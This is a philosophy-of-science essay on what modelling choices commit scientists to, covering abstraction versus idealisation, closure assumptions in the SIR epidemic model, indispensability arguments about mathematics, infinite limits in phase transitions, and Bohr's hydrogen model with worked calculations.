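A modelling choice can commit someone to the claim that something exists, that certain concepts fit the world, or that whatever the model leaves out does not affect the result. Quine's criterion deals only with existence. His notion of ideology identifies the concepts a theory uses, but does not establish whether they fit the world. Neither covers omissions, which depend on closure assumptions, meaning assumptions that nothing relevant has been left out. Doctors make these assumptions when they reason by elimination.

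The SIR model has few ontological commitments. Someone who applies it to an outbreak in a town is committed to the existence of people, some of whom are infected. They are also committed to numbers, because in Quine's form the model begins "there is a number β and there is a number γ such that, at every time t", followed by the equations. Few people other than philosophers of mathematics would object to the numbers, but an epidemiologist might doubt that the same β fits every week of the epidemic. The equations don't require a germ, since they contain nothing about what passes from one person to another.

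For the model's concepts to apply, everyone has to belong to exactly one of the three groups at any time, and everyone in the infected group has to be infectious. This fits measles fairly well, because people who recover are nearly always immune for life. It fits tuberculosis badly, because many people carry the bacteria for years without being ill or infecting anybody. They don't belong in the infected group, but they aren't uninfected or recovered either. A modeller who adds a fourth group for them introduces a new concept, but the model still covers the same people.

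The commitment someone makes by leaving something out of a model depends on the conclusion they draw from it. The equations have no term for births. An epidemiologist who uses them to model a short wave of influenza is committed only to the reasonable claim that a few months of births hardly matter. One who uses them to forecast ten years of measles is committed to the claim that ten years of births hardly matter, which is false. The equations are the same in both cases, so we can't find the commitment by inspecting them. Leaving out the patients' names carries no such commitment, because nobody draws a conclusion that depends on them.

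## Leaving out versus misdescribing: abstraction and idealisation

The SIR model of epidemics leaves out births and falsely assumes that everyone mixes evenly. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, calls the first kind of simplification abstraction and the second idealisation. An abstract description leaves things out but is still literally true, while an idealised one keeps things simple by treating a thing as having features it clearly lacks. Martin Jones (later Thomson-Jones) had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2005. Stuart and Kozlov, in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, report that this view still dominates the field.

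The word "abstract" can cause confusion because philosophers also call numbers abstract, meaning that they aren't physical objects. Elliott-Graves (2012), in *Abstract and Complete*, separates the two meanings and argues that abstraction in the sense of omission differs from idealisation.

Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest kind of model in evolutionary biology, which tracks how common the different versions of a single gene are in a population. Describing animals only by these frequencies is an abstraction, since the animals do have them, along with much else. Assuming that the gene never mutates is almost certainly an idealisation. Godfrey-Smith also points out that idealisation, unlike abstraction, is optional. Scientists could try to write only what they believe to be literally true, but they would have to give up a lot of useful work.

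### Degrees of abstraction and deliberate falsehood

Every description leaves something out, so it makes more sense to ask how abstract a description is than whether it is abstract. Stuart and Kozlov report that, on Arnon Levy's definition, one description is more abstract than another if it gives less information about the same target. For example, "mammal" is more abstract than "red-tailed chipmunk".

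On this definition, an abstract description can be false. "Reptile" is about as abstract as "mammal", but it is false of a chipmunk. A model can therefore be both abstract and idealised, even about a single feature. The SIR model seems to be a counterexample to Godfrey-Smith's view that a model can be both only with respect to different features. The model describes everyone's contacts with one number, β, which is much less detailed than a survey of who meets whom, and it wrongly assumes that people mix evenly. Dividing the population into age groups that each mixed evenly would make the model less abstract, but it would still be idealised.

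Idealisation also differs from error. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, describes idealisations as strategic falsehoods. Scientists remove an error when they find that it is false, but they know from the start that an idealisation is false, so if they remove one they must have some other reason.

Frigg disagrees, and holds that whether a model idealises depends on the target, not on anyone's beliefs. Until the late 1990s, global climate models represented the atmosphere, the oceans and the land surface but ignored vegetation. Plants affect the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, which affects the temperatures the models calculate. Frigg therefore counts the omission of plants as an idealisation, and says it would have been an abstraction if plants had no such effect.

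Frigg is right that a modeller's beliefs can't make a false description of the climate true. But a word for the falsehoods modellers know about is still useful, because modellers can warn people about those and try to estimate how much they affect the results. Kermack and McKendrick gave such a warning when they listed their five doubtful assumptions about rats. If we reserve "idealisation" for known falsehoods, we would call an unnoticed one an error.

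### Friction, infinite populations and averages

Abstraction is hard to tell from idealisation when a factor is missing from an equation. In a standard example, physicists ignore friction and calculate that a block on a 30-degree slope accelerates at g sin 30°, or 4.9 metres per second squared. They may have left friction unmentioned or described it as zero. Philosophers classify such cases differently. King (2025), in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, counts removing the term for air resistance as an abstraction, while Frigg counts ignoring the friction and air resistance on a playground swing as an idealisation.

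For the sliding block, we can settle the question by looking at the physics. Newton's second law equates mass times acceleration with the total force on an object. For a block of mass m on a slope of angle θ, the full equation is:

ma = mg sin θ − μmg cos θ

Here a is the acceleration, g is the strength of gravity and μ measures how much the surfaces grip. Physicists who write ma = mg sin θ are giving the total force, so their equation is correct only if friction is zero. If μ is 0.2, the real acceleration is 3.2 metres per second squared, and their answer is about 50% too high. They could write instead that gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force of mg sin θ. This is true with or without friction, but it isn't enough to calculate how fast the block will slide. Godfrey-Smith points out that it can be quite hard simply to omit something from an equation. Modellers usually have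 to imagine the factor absent, even if they say they have merely left it out.

Frigg proposes that an omission is an abstraction only if it is "wholesale", meaning that the missing feature does not belong to any aspect of the target that the model represents. A model of a swing represents forces, and friction is a force, so leaving out friction misrepresents the swing. The model doesn't represent colours, so leaving out the colour of the seat is harmless. But this test doesn't fit Frigg's own example of early climate models, which left out plants wholesale. Frigg counts this omission as an idealisation because plants affect the temperature, so the classification there depends on whether the missing factor influences something the model represents.

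The same problem arises with infinite populations. A biologist may write an equation for gene frequencies without mentioning the size of the population. Suppose two versions of a gene are equally good for survival and each has a frequency of 50%. The usual equation keeps them at 50% forever. In a real population the frequencies drift, because some animals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a population of 50 animals with two copies of the gene each, the typical change is about 5 percentage points in one generation. In a population of 50,000 it is about 0.16 points, and only in an infinite population is it zero. The biologist has therefore assumed an infinite population, even if the assumption is unstated.

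An equation George Price published in the 1970s avoids this assumption. It divides the change in the average value of a trait in a population from one generation to the next into the part due to some parents leaving more offspring than others and the part due to offspring differing from their parents. Godfrey-Smith says we can treat the equation as a literal description, because its fitness values record how well each parent actually reproduced in that generation. For the same reason, using it to predict the next generation requires further assumptions.

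Averages can also be either abstractions or idealisations, depending on how people use them. King calls treating many things as one "abstraction by aggregation", and gives the example of describing the energies of many gas molecules by a single temperature. Suppose that early in an outbreak, half the people in a town would each infect 0.8 others a day, and the other half would each infect 0.2. Someone who reports the average, 0.5, leaves out the differences without saying anything false.

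A modeller who puts 0.5 into the SIR model as β also assumes that the average holds among infected people. But sociable people may catch the disease more often as well as spread it more. If they are four times as likely to catch it, they make up 80% of the early cases, and the average among infected people is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 a day, even though 0.5 is correct for the town as a whole. Over five infectious days, each case then leads to 3.4 others rather than 2.5.

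Godfrey-Smith also warns against treating a summary as an additional thing in the world. One of his examples is Richard Lewontin's criticism of work on heritability. Heritability measures how much of a trait's variation across a population is associated with genetic variation, but people easily mistake this statistic for a cause at work inside each individual.

### How an omission becomes a claim

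In both the sliding block and the town's average examples, someone starts with a true statement about part of the situation and then reasons as if it covered everything relevant. The example of births in the SIR model shows exactly where this happens.

An epidemiologist can say that infection removes people from the susceptible group at a rate of βSI. This is compatible with any number of births. The model's first equation, dS/dt = −βSI, is a stronger statement, because dS/dt is the total rate of change in S from all causes. The equation requires the extra premise that nothing except infection changes S.

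We can work out what this premise excludes. Let people be born and die at the same rate, μ, so that the population stays the same size, and let all newborns be susceptible. The full equation is then:

dS/dt = μ − βSI − μS

The two equations agree only if μ − μS is zero. This happens if there are no births or deaths, or if everyone is still susceptible, in which case newborns exactly replace the susceptible people who die. Once an epidemic has started, anyone who relies on the shorter equation is therefore assuming that μ is zero or too small to matter.

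This assumption matters a great deal for measles. In the shorter equation, S can never rise, so once it has fallen below 1/R0, infections decline for good. Measles has an R0 of roughly 15, so infections grow whenever more than 1/15 of the population, or 6.7%, is susceptible. A large epidemic leaves hardly anyone susceptible, but if the birth rate is 2% a year, births bring S back to 6.7% in about three and a half years, and a new epidemic can begin. A prediction from the SIR model that measles would never return would therefore be wrong, because the model leaves out births. With the same birth rate, births during a three-month wave of influenza amount to only 0.5% of the population.

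The extra premise is a closure assumption. In general form, suppose that a result Y depends on factors c, which a model includes, and on other factors u, which it doesn't, so that Y = F(c, u). A modeller who calculates Y from c alone, as f(c), assumes that:

F(c, u) = f(c), to within an acceptable error, for every value that u takes in the cases of interest

A model can leave out an important factor and still be accurate if that factor stays constant, because the modeller can include its effect in a parameter. For example, the weather affects fleas, but Kermack and McKendrick's constant rates might have suited plague in Bombay if the weather there had been the same all year.

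Whether a closure assumption is reasonable also depends on the result the modeller wants. King makes a similar point about explanation. Before leaving a feature out, we have to establish that removing it makes no significant difference. But a feature such as the elasticity of a pendulum's string, King's example, may make no difference to one thing we want to explain and matter a lot to another.

Some omissions are harder to repair than others. An epidemiologist can restore births to the SIR model by adding a few terms. But a new strain that reinfects recovered people requires new groups, which a model with a fixed list of groups can't produce. *From episodes to populations* draws this distinction for models of evolution. Ignoring air resistance removes a small factor that physicists can put back without changing the model's structure, but modelling all life on Earth with a fixed system of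 differential equations excludes the process by which new kinds of things arise.

Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, shows why it is difficult to write out a closure assumption in full, as a list of everything that must not interfere. The example is the law that a heated metal bar grows in proportion to its length and the rise in temperature. A 10-metre steel rail that warms by 30°C grows by about 3.6 mm, but not if someone is hammering on the end of it. Adding "unless someone hammers on it" doesn't fix the law, because soft blows might only push the bar along a slippery surface without compressing it. Other things might also interfere, such as a rigid casing around the bar. Lange writes that we seem driven to add "in the absence of other relevant factors". This leads to a dilemma that Lange credits to Carl Hempel and that Earman and Roberts (1999) quote in *Ceteris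 Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*. The law is false without the added clause but empty with it, since nobody has said which factors are relevant.

The dilemma is less serious for people who apply a model to a particular case. An epidemiologist who forecasts next month's influenza cases can claim that everything missing from the model will change the total by less than 10%. This is a definite claim, and next month's count can show whether the forecast was off by more than that. The epidemiologist can check some likely sources of error in advance, such as school holidays or a cold spell, but nobody can check them all, because the forecast might fail for a reason that no one has thought of.

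People can also use a description without treating it as complete. A street map without contour lines does not imply that a town is flat. On a hiking map with contour lines every 10 metres, however, a blank area means that the ground is nearly level, because readers know that the mapmaker drew every contour. Even the street map can mislead someone who uses it for the wrong purpose. If a walker covers 5 km an hour, a 10 km route takes two hours on level ground, but a traditional rule among British hillwalkers adds an hour for every 600 metres of climbing. A walker who uses the street map and allows two hours is making an assumption that the mapmaker did not make, namely that hills make no difference.

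### Other ways to draw the line

Mäki compares idealisations to the controls in a laboratory experiment, and thinks it is a mistake to treat them as false statements. An economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero is removing foreign trade from the model to study something else. The economist might mean that trade is negligible for this purpose, that the model applies only to economies that are closed or nearly so, that the mathematics is easier without trade, or that a later version of the model will include it. None of these claims implies that the country doesn't trade, and any of them could be true.

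But not all of these claims give us reason to believe the model's results. The claim that trade is negligible is a closure assumption, and we can check it against the facts. It is more plausible for the United States, whose exports are worth about a tenth of its national income, than for the Netherlands, where the figure is over three-quarters. Easier mathematics isn't evidence about trade in either country. On Mäki's account, then, economists aren't asserting something obviously false, but they still need a true claim about trade before they can apply their results. Mäki adds that explicit idealisations are at least fairly easy to see, compared with the massive amount that modellers leave out without mentioning it.

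Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, objects that abstraction involves more than leaving things out. Her example is the work of Marie Tharp, an oceanographer who mapped the Atlantic floor in the 1950s from ships' echo soundings. Tharp and her colleagues plotted the depths along each ship's route, exaggerating heights by a factor of 40 relative to distances. Tharp then sketched in the mountains, and the team filled the gaps between routes with what they called "educated guesses". She drew and shaded the seabed as if the ocean had been drained and the sun were shining on it. Her work showed a valley running along the crest of an underwater mountain range, which suggested that the continents had drifted apart, and the maps later helped to persuade geologists of plate tectonics.

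Sánchez-Dorado concludes that omission and distortion are hard to separate in practice, because Tharp couldn't remove the water without inventing the shadows. She also concludes that abstraction includes finding a pattern in scattered data. *Idealization and abstraction in scientific modeling* similarly describes abstraction as extracting features rather than subtracting them, and treats both abstraction and idealisation as forms of selective attention.

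This seems right as an account of how Tharp worked, but it doesn't settle which conclusions are safe to draw from the finished drawings. Nobody would infer from the missing water that the Atlantic is dry. However, a reader who took the slopes at face value would be badly mistaken, since a slope that looks like 45 degrees is really about 1.4 degrees. The mountains in the gaps were hypotheses about places where no ship had taken soundings, rather than omissions or deliberate falsehoods, and later voyages could test them.

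We also can't tell what a description leaves out until we know what it describes. Stuart and Kozlov argue that modellers don't always have a fixed target, and compare some modelling to abstract painting. A painter might start with a tree and remove all trace of it, until the picture represents something else, such as harmony. Piet Mondrian seems to have painted some of his compositions without starting from any object. Stuart and Kozlov call this "generative" abstraction, and contrast it with "subtractive" abstraction, in which the target stays the same and the modeller only removes details. If a model's target has changed, a list of what the modeller removed from the old target doesn't show what the model leaves out of the new one.

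Other models describe systems that don't exist. When biologists say they are studying a population too simple to be found in nature, Godfrey-Smith takes this literally and regards the population as imaginary. *Missing Systems And The Face Value Practice* (Thomson-Jones, 2010) calls such things "missing systems" and judges three proposals for making sense of them inadequate. If an epidemiologist imagines a town where nobody is ever born, an equation without births describes that town correctly and leaves nothing out. It becomes a misdescription only when the epidemiologist uses it to forecast ten years of measles in a real town.

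## Does relying on a model commit us to the things it describes?

An epidemiologist can imagine a town where nobody is ever born without believing that there is one. But scientists also rely on atoms and viruses, and nearly all of them believe in those. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that relying on something can oblige us to believe in it, even if the thing is a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (1998) gives their indispensability argument in roughly this form:

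1. We ought to believe in all and only the things that our best scientific theories cannot do without.
2. Our best scientific theories cannot do without mathematical objects.
3. So we ought to believe in mathematical objects.

People who defend the first premise usually appeal to naturalism and confirmational holism. Naturalism, in Quine's sense, is the view that philosophy has no standpoint above science, so we should believe in things only for scientific reasons. Confirmational holism is the view that evidence supports a theory as a whole. On this view, if astronomers find a planet where they calculated it would be, they have confirmed the mathematics along with the law of gravity.

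A theory can do without something only if removing it leaves a theory that is still attractive, meaning reasonably simple and able to explain things. Being removable is not enough, because a theorem by the logician William Craig implies that we could remove any kind of theoretical entity from a theory and keep its observable consequences, though the result is usually an unmanageable list of axioms. Hartry Field challenged the premise that science cannot do without numbers by rewriting a large part of Newton's theory of gravity without them, but nobody has done this for the whole of physics.

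### Oceans without a floor

Taken literally, the first premise covers much more than numbers. Physicists routinely analyse waves on infinitely deep water, blocks on frictionless planes, and fluids that are continuous at every scale. If their best theories can't do without these things, the premise implies that we ought to believe they exist.

Penelope Maddy based an objection on such cases in the 1990s. She pointed out that scientists believe some parts of a successful theory, tolerate others, and reject others outright. She therefore gave up holism, which implies that scientists ought to believe all the parts equally, and kept naturalism, the view that philosophers should respect how scientists work.

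Atoms are the main historical example in *On the question of realism* (Maddy, 2020). Chemists used atoms in their theories throughout the nineteenth century, but some doubted that atoms were real until Jean Perrin studied the jittering of tiny grains in liquid, in experiments beginning around 1908. Maddy argues that atoms belonged to the best theory before Perrin's experiments but were fully confirmed only afterwards. A theory's need for atoms was therefore not enough to establish that they existed.

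Maddy thought mathematics was more like the bottomless ocean than like atoms after Perrin, because physicists use whatever mathematics works and don't treat its usefulness as evidence that it is true. She added that mathematicians who debate new axioms for set theory argue from within mathematics. If their evidence came from physics, they should be following the latest experiments.

Elliott Sober reached a similar conclusion by treating evidence as support for one theory over another. Data on plague deaths in Bombay can support a model that includes seasons over one that doesn't, but both models use calculus, so the data can't support calculus over any alternative.

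### Limits in place of ideal objects

Quine had an answer for the bottomless ocean. In *Word and Object* (1960), he treated talk of ideal objects as shorthand for statements about limits. The speed c of a small wave on water is given by:

c² = (gλ/2π) tanh(2πh/λ)

Here λ is the wavelength, h is the depth and g is the strength of gravity. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows, and assuming infinite depth means replacing it with 1. For waves 100 metres long in an ocean 4 km deep, this makes no measurable difference, and both formulas give 12.5 metres per second. For a tsunami in the same ocean, whose wavelength can be 200 km, the full formula gives about 200 metres per second, while assuming infinite depth gives about 560.

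A physicist can replace the description of a bottomless ocean with the statement that c² gets closer to gλ/2π as the water gets deeper relative to the wavelength. This statement is true of real oceans and doesn't require an ideal one to exist. It still refers to numbers, so Quine could use the paraphrase to give up ideal oceans and keep his argument for mathematical objects.

The example also suggests how someone can be a realist about idealised models, holding that they succeed because they get something right about the world. Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, proposes that a false assumption is harmless if it implies a less specific truth that, together with the laws of nature, is enough to give the prediction. Assuming that the ocean is infinitely deep implies that it is deeper than half a wavelength, which is true of the real ocean for waves 100 metres long. At any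 depth greater than that, the error in the predicted speed is below 0.2%.

Without Saatsi's condition about laws, almost any successful model would pass. Ptolemy's astronomers predicted the planets' positions well using circles upon circles. In Saatsi's view, their model still doesn't get the solar system right in the required sense, because no arrangement of such circles, however detailed, would describe it faithfully.

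Continuous fluids are more difficult for Quine. He could say that water behaves more and more like a continuous fluid as its molecules become smaller and more numerous. But an engineer who designs a pipe can't calculate with the molecules instead. Continuous fluids are therefore dispensable if the test is whether scientists could do without them in principle, but not if it is whether they can in practice. Azzouni (2009), in *Evading Truth Commitments*, argues that the indispensability argument concerns practice, since what scientists assert is a practical matter.

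Mark Colyvan defends the indispensability argument by reading naturalism differently. If philosophy is part of science, philosophers can criticise scientists' attitudes as well as record them. A physicist who uses numbers but declines to believe in them might be inconsistent, and Putnam called this "intellectual dishonesty". Colyvan's reply is fair against anyone who treats scientists' opinions as final. But the chemists who doubted atoms had a good reason, because nobody had yet produced direct evidence of them. Colyvan has to explain why the lack of such evidence doesn't matter for numbers. Perrin eventually found it for atoms by studying how they move grains suspended in water, but Colyvan can't promise a similar experiment for numbers, because they have no physical effects.

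Michael Resnik tried to use the idealised cases to support the argument. Newton calculated the orbit of a single planet around a fixed star, knowing that no planet is alone in this way. According to Resnik, Newton still had to take the mathematics as true, or he could not have trusted the deduction. Field's work suggests that the mathematics would only need to be "conservative", a condition that false mathematics could meet. Roughly, mathematics is conservative if adding it to a theory about physical things never yields a conclusion about those things that didn't already follow from the theory.

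### Saying without believing

Astronomers often treat Jupiter as a point with mass but no size. Azzouni explains that they can do this honestly by asserting only what the theory implies about Jupiter's pull on the Sun. They use the rest of the theory without asserting it. Philosophers have tried to treat mathematics in a similar way, but they disagree about which step in the argument to reject.

Mary Leng regards the mathematics in science as a useful fiction. When a prediction succeeds, we have reason to think that the planets move as they would if numbers existed and the equations were true, but no further reason to think that numbers exist.

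The best objection to Leng is that mathematics sometimes seems to explain things. Piccone (2026), in *Indispensable Infinities*, sets out Alan Baker's version of the indispensability argument, which covers only things with an indispensable role in scientific explanations. Baker's well-known example is the periodical cicada, an insect that emerges every 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. If their cycles once coincided, a 12-year cicada would meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time it emerged, while a 13-year cicada would meet it only every 52 years. Leng could reply that the explanation is a fact about years, since 13 years can't be divided into equal periods of two or more whole years. That reply works for one species, but it is harder to state without numbers why prime periods in general are good at avoiding shorter cycles.

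Stephen Yablo compares talk of numbers to figures of speech. Someone who says they have butterflies in their stomach is telling us something true about their nerves, and it would be silly to ask whether the butterflies exist. Azzouni objects that scientists draw conclusions from mathematics and then assert them outright, as an engineer does after calculating that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes. If the mathematical premises were only a pretence, those conclusions, and most of science, would be pretence too.

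The engineer would have trouble using the method that worked for Jupiter, which is to assert only what the theory implies about the bridge and not about numbers, because "it will hold 40 tonnes" already contains a number. Azzouni argues that scientists cannot represent everything they need to without mathematics, so they have no separate physical part to assert. This seems to be a serious problem for Yablo and Leng, though they could answer that a figure of speech can convey something true even when nobody can put it literally. For example, people described moods with metaphors long before anyone could describe them in other terms.

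Azzouni accepts that the mathematics is true but denies that this commits anyone to mathematical objects. He rejects Quine's criterion, and thinks that "there is a prime number above a hundred" can be true although no such thing exists. He therefore has to explain what "exists" adds to "there is", and he answers that real things are independent of our minds and language, while mathematical objects are not. Quine's followers can reply that this is a substantial theory about numbers and needs its own argument. Azzouni's use of "there is" does match how people talk about fiction, since few would deny that there are detectives in novels who are cleverer than any real detective.

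### Can a finite kettle boil?

Boiling is a harder case than the ocean because the infinite system seems to have a feature that every finite one lacks. Physicists usually define a phase transition, such as boiling or freezing, as a point where a system's free energy has a kink or another sharp mathematical break. (Free energy is a quantity that determines which state a substance settles into.) Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of molecules, gives the free energy F as:

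F = −kT ln Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all the system's possible states

Here T is the temperature, E is the energy of a state and k is a constant. In simple models of a finite system, Z is a sum of finitely many terms that each change smoothly with temperature, so Z and F change smoothly too. A kink can appear only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of molecules and the volume grow without bound while the ratio between them stays fixed. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, which is a finite number, so by the standard definition water boiling in a kettle does not undergo a phase transition.

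We can calculate how far a real kettle is from having a kink. Suppose, to keep things simple, that N molecules of water at constant pressure are always either all liquid or all vapour. The probability that they are vapour is:

1 / (1 + e^(−NL(T − T₀)/kT₀²))

Here T₀ is the boiling point and L is the energy needed to vaporise one molecule. With 100 molecules, this probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 1.25°C. With a litre of water, the same rise happens over about 4 × 10^−24°C. The curve is still smooth, but no thermometer could distinguish it from a jump.

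John Norton answers the puzzle by distinguishing approximation from idealisation. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the target system. He uses "idealisation" more narrowly than usual, to mean another system, often an imaginary one, that the inexact description fits exactly. For example, saying that a real stone has a speed of roughly gt after falling through thin air for t seconds is an approximation. A physicist who instead imagines a stone falling through a vacuum, where the speed is exactly gt, has introduced an idealisation.

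The choice hardly matters for falling stones, but Norton showed that it can matter with infinite limits. As a solid shaped like a rugby ball gets longer, with its radius fixed at 1 metre at the widest point, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36 per metre. Its shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is exactly 2 per metre. We should therefore use the limit of the ratios to describe very long rugby balls, because the infinite cylinder gives the wrong answer.

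On Norton's account, the same goes for boiling. The curve with a kink is an extremely good approximation to the kettle's smooth curve, so nobody has to believe in an infinite kettle, or even imagine one. We do have to loosen the definition of a phase transition to mean a change so abrupt that a curve with a sharp break describes it well. This is a small concession, since people knew that water boils long before they had heard of free energy.

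Robert Batterman holds that such answers miss what physicists use the infinite limit to explain. He thinks phase transitions are real physical discontinuities and that a smooth curve misrepresents them. His main example is universality, the fact that very different materials behave alike near a critical point. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero, roughly halving each time the temperature gets eight times closer to the critical value. This holds for many fluids, and the magnetisation of some magnets shrinks in the same way.

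Physicists explain the agreement with a method called renormalisation. They repeatedly average over a model's small-scale details and find that models of very different materials end up at the same "fixed point". The fixed point describes a system in which fluctuations extend over unlimited distances, which can't happen in a finite amount of fluid. Batterman argues that a complete account of the molecules in one finite fluid would not explain why other materials behave like it, and that the explanation requires treating the system as infinite.

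Batterman is right that we can't explain why different materials behave alike by describing one of them in more detail, but the explanation doesn't require an infinite system to exist. When physicists apply the averaging to a large finite system, the system comes very close to the fixed point before its size begins to matter. The shared behaviour should therefore hold until the temperature is extremely close to critical, and then blur. Experimenters have seen such blurring in liquid helium confined to narrow gaps. Saatsi similarly holds that physicists may need the infinite limit to represent and reason about large finite systems, but that their predictions succeed because of facts about finite systems alone. He grants that explanation raises further issues that an account of predictive success doesn't settle.

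### Believing only what the models share

If several models fit the evidence equally well, we could believe only what they have in common. Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, recommends this for models of the universe. In the standard model, most matter is cold dark matter, which nobody has seen. It is meant to explain why galaxies rotate faster, and light from distant objects bends more, than the gravity of visible matter can account for. Profumo is a realist about this pattern, which every adequate model has to reproduce, but agnostic about dark matter particles, since some physicists try to explain the pattern with different laws of gravity.

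The rule also applies to the numbers in a model. Astronomers study the oldest light in the universe to learn how strong the early ripples in matter were (A) and how much of the light was scattered on its way to us (τ). The data fix the combination Ae^(−2τ) much more tightly than either quantity alone. Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.06 and A by about 2% leaves the combination unchanged, so Profumo would trust the combination more than the separate values.

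Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, applies a similar rule to the question of whether chance governs the world. Suppose someone doubles a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The starting number determines everything that follows. But if they pick the starting number at random and record only whether each number is in the lower or upper half of the range, the record has exactly the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses. Someone who sees only the record can't tell whether there was one random choice at the start or one at every step. Nolland recommends believing in the possible records and their probabilities, and suspending judgement about which process produced them.

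Nolland's rule has three conditions. Evidence must support the shared feature within a stated range of observations, every admissible model that fits those observations must preserve the feature, and we must be able to identify it without relying on what only some of the models add. The first condition is needed because every model in these examples uses numbers. If being shared were enough, the rule would commit us to numbers, as Quine and Putnam concluded. Maddy and Sober disagreed with Quine about whether evidence can support that commitment.

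The second condition depends on which models are admissible. Profumo admits any model that assigns probabilities to the same kind of data, is mathematically well defined, and hasn't already been ruled out by observation. These requirements are deliberately loose, and they admit too many models. In one such model, the universe began last week, with old-looking galaxies and light already on its way to us. This model can assign every observation the same probability as the standard model does, so it meets all three requirements. The two models don't share a hot early universe, so by this rule we should suspend judgement about whether there was one.

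Profumo responds to the worry about arbitrary models by noting that cosmologists don't treat them as serious alternatives. But cosmologists reject last Tuesday's universe because it is contrived and explains nothing. If simplicity and explanation can exclude a model from the set, it is unclear why they can't also favour one model within it, such as one with dark matter particles. Nolland allows such considerations to favour a model, but regards the beliefs they support as more provisional. The beliefs that the rule supports would be provisional too, since they depend on which models someone considered too contrived to include.

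A set of models can also be too narrow. Suppose that in 1927 an epidemiologist had collected every constant-rate model that roughly fitted the plague deaths in Bombay. In all of them, the epidemic began to decline because too few susceptible rats remained. An epidemiologist following the rule would have believed this, and Bacaër's later work on the seasons gives good reason to think it was false. If the set had included even one model with seasons, the rule would no longer have supported the belief.

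Nolland could reply that the rule concerns every admissible model, including those no one has written down, and that people can misidentify what the models share. This protects the rule but makes it hard to use, because scientists can compare only the models they have. In practice, the rule is better at removing beliefs than at supporting them. If two good models disagree about dark matter particles, the observations they both fit can't decide between them. Even when all the available models agree, we still have to ask how people chose them and whether anyone tried to build one that disagreed.

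## Why scientists idealise, and whether the false parts can be isolated

Scientists put falsehoods into their models for several reasons, and whether a falsehood is justified depends partly on the reason. Weisberg (2007) distinguished three practices in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argued in *Idealization* that each needs its own justification.

The first practice is Galilean idealisation, which means simplifying a problem to make it solvable and putting the complications back later. Newton, for example, first calculated the planets' orbits as if the sun were fixed, and later let the sun and planets move around their common centre of gravity. The simplification is justified because scientists can correct it as their mathematics and computers improve. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) report Robert Batterman's complaint that this justification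 is paradoxical, since it makes an idealisation acceptable only because scientists will be able to remove it.

In minimalist idealisation, a scientist includes only the core causes of a phenomenon and has no plans to add the rest, on the grounds that this isolates what matters. The Ising model, for example, treats a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Real magnets are far more complicated, but a physicist who wants to know why magnets lose their magnetism when heated may learn less from a more detailed model.

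The third practice is to build several models that contradict each other. Nuclear physicists sometimes treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, which gives good estimates of the energy that holds it together. At other times they treat its particles as moving almost independently in separate orbits, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of particles, such as 50 or 82 protons, are unusually stable. A nucleus can't be both, but physicists may need both models if no single model does everything they want.

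The same assumption can belong to more than one of these practices. An epidemiologist might assume that everyone in a town mixes evenly because nobody has surveyed their contacts yet, or because the aim is to show what contagion does by itself. The epidemiologist would want to replace the assumption after a survey only in the first case.

### Bohr's atom

Ernan McMullin, who gave Galilean idealisation its name in 1985, argued that successful corrections are evidence that a model was on the right track. His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron orbits a nucleus and can have only certain energies. When the electron drops from one energy level to a lower one, the atom gives off light with a wavelength λ:

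1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers that label the lower and higher levels. R is the Rydberg constant, which physicists had already measured from the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Bohr calculated it from more basic quantities:

R = 2π²mZ²e⁴/(h³c)

In this formula, m is the electron's mass, e is its charge, h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light, and Z is the charge of the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen and 2 for helium. *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (Vickers, 2012) reports that the result for hydrogen agreed with the measured value to within 1%.

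Bohr had assumed that the nucleus stays still, as if it were infinitely heavy. Ionised helium has lost one of its two electrons, so it has a single electron, like hydrogen. Under this assumption, because R depends on Z², Bohr's formula made R exactly 4 times as large for ionised helium as for hydrogen. AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* reports that the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler pointed out that the measured ratio was about 4.0016. The difference shifts a blue helium line at 469 nanometres by only 0.19 nanometres, but Fowler's measurements were accurate enough to reveal it.

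In reality, the electron and the nucleus both move around their common centre of mass. To allow for this, Bohr replaced the electron's mass m with the "reduced mass" μ, where M is the mass of the nucleus:

μ = mM/(m + M) = m/(1 + m/M)

A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the correction divides hydrogen's Rydberg constant by 1 + 1/1,836, which lowers it by about one part in 1,800. A helium nucleus is about 7,294 times as heavy as an electron and moves less, so the constant for helium falls by only one part in 7,300. The new ratio is:

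4 × (1 + 1/1,836) / (1 + 1/7,294) = 4.00163

This agrees with Fowler's measurement. Bohr could not adjust the answer, because physicists already knew the masses from other experiments. The correction also followed from the model, which already contained a nucleus and an electron that attract each other. If helium's spectrum had nothing to do with an electron and a nucleus moving around each other, it would be a strange coincidence that their masses gave the right ratio. McMullin concluded that such corrections work only if the original model has roughly the structure of the real thing, and called them "perhaps the strongest grounds for the thesis of scientific realism".

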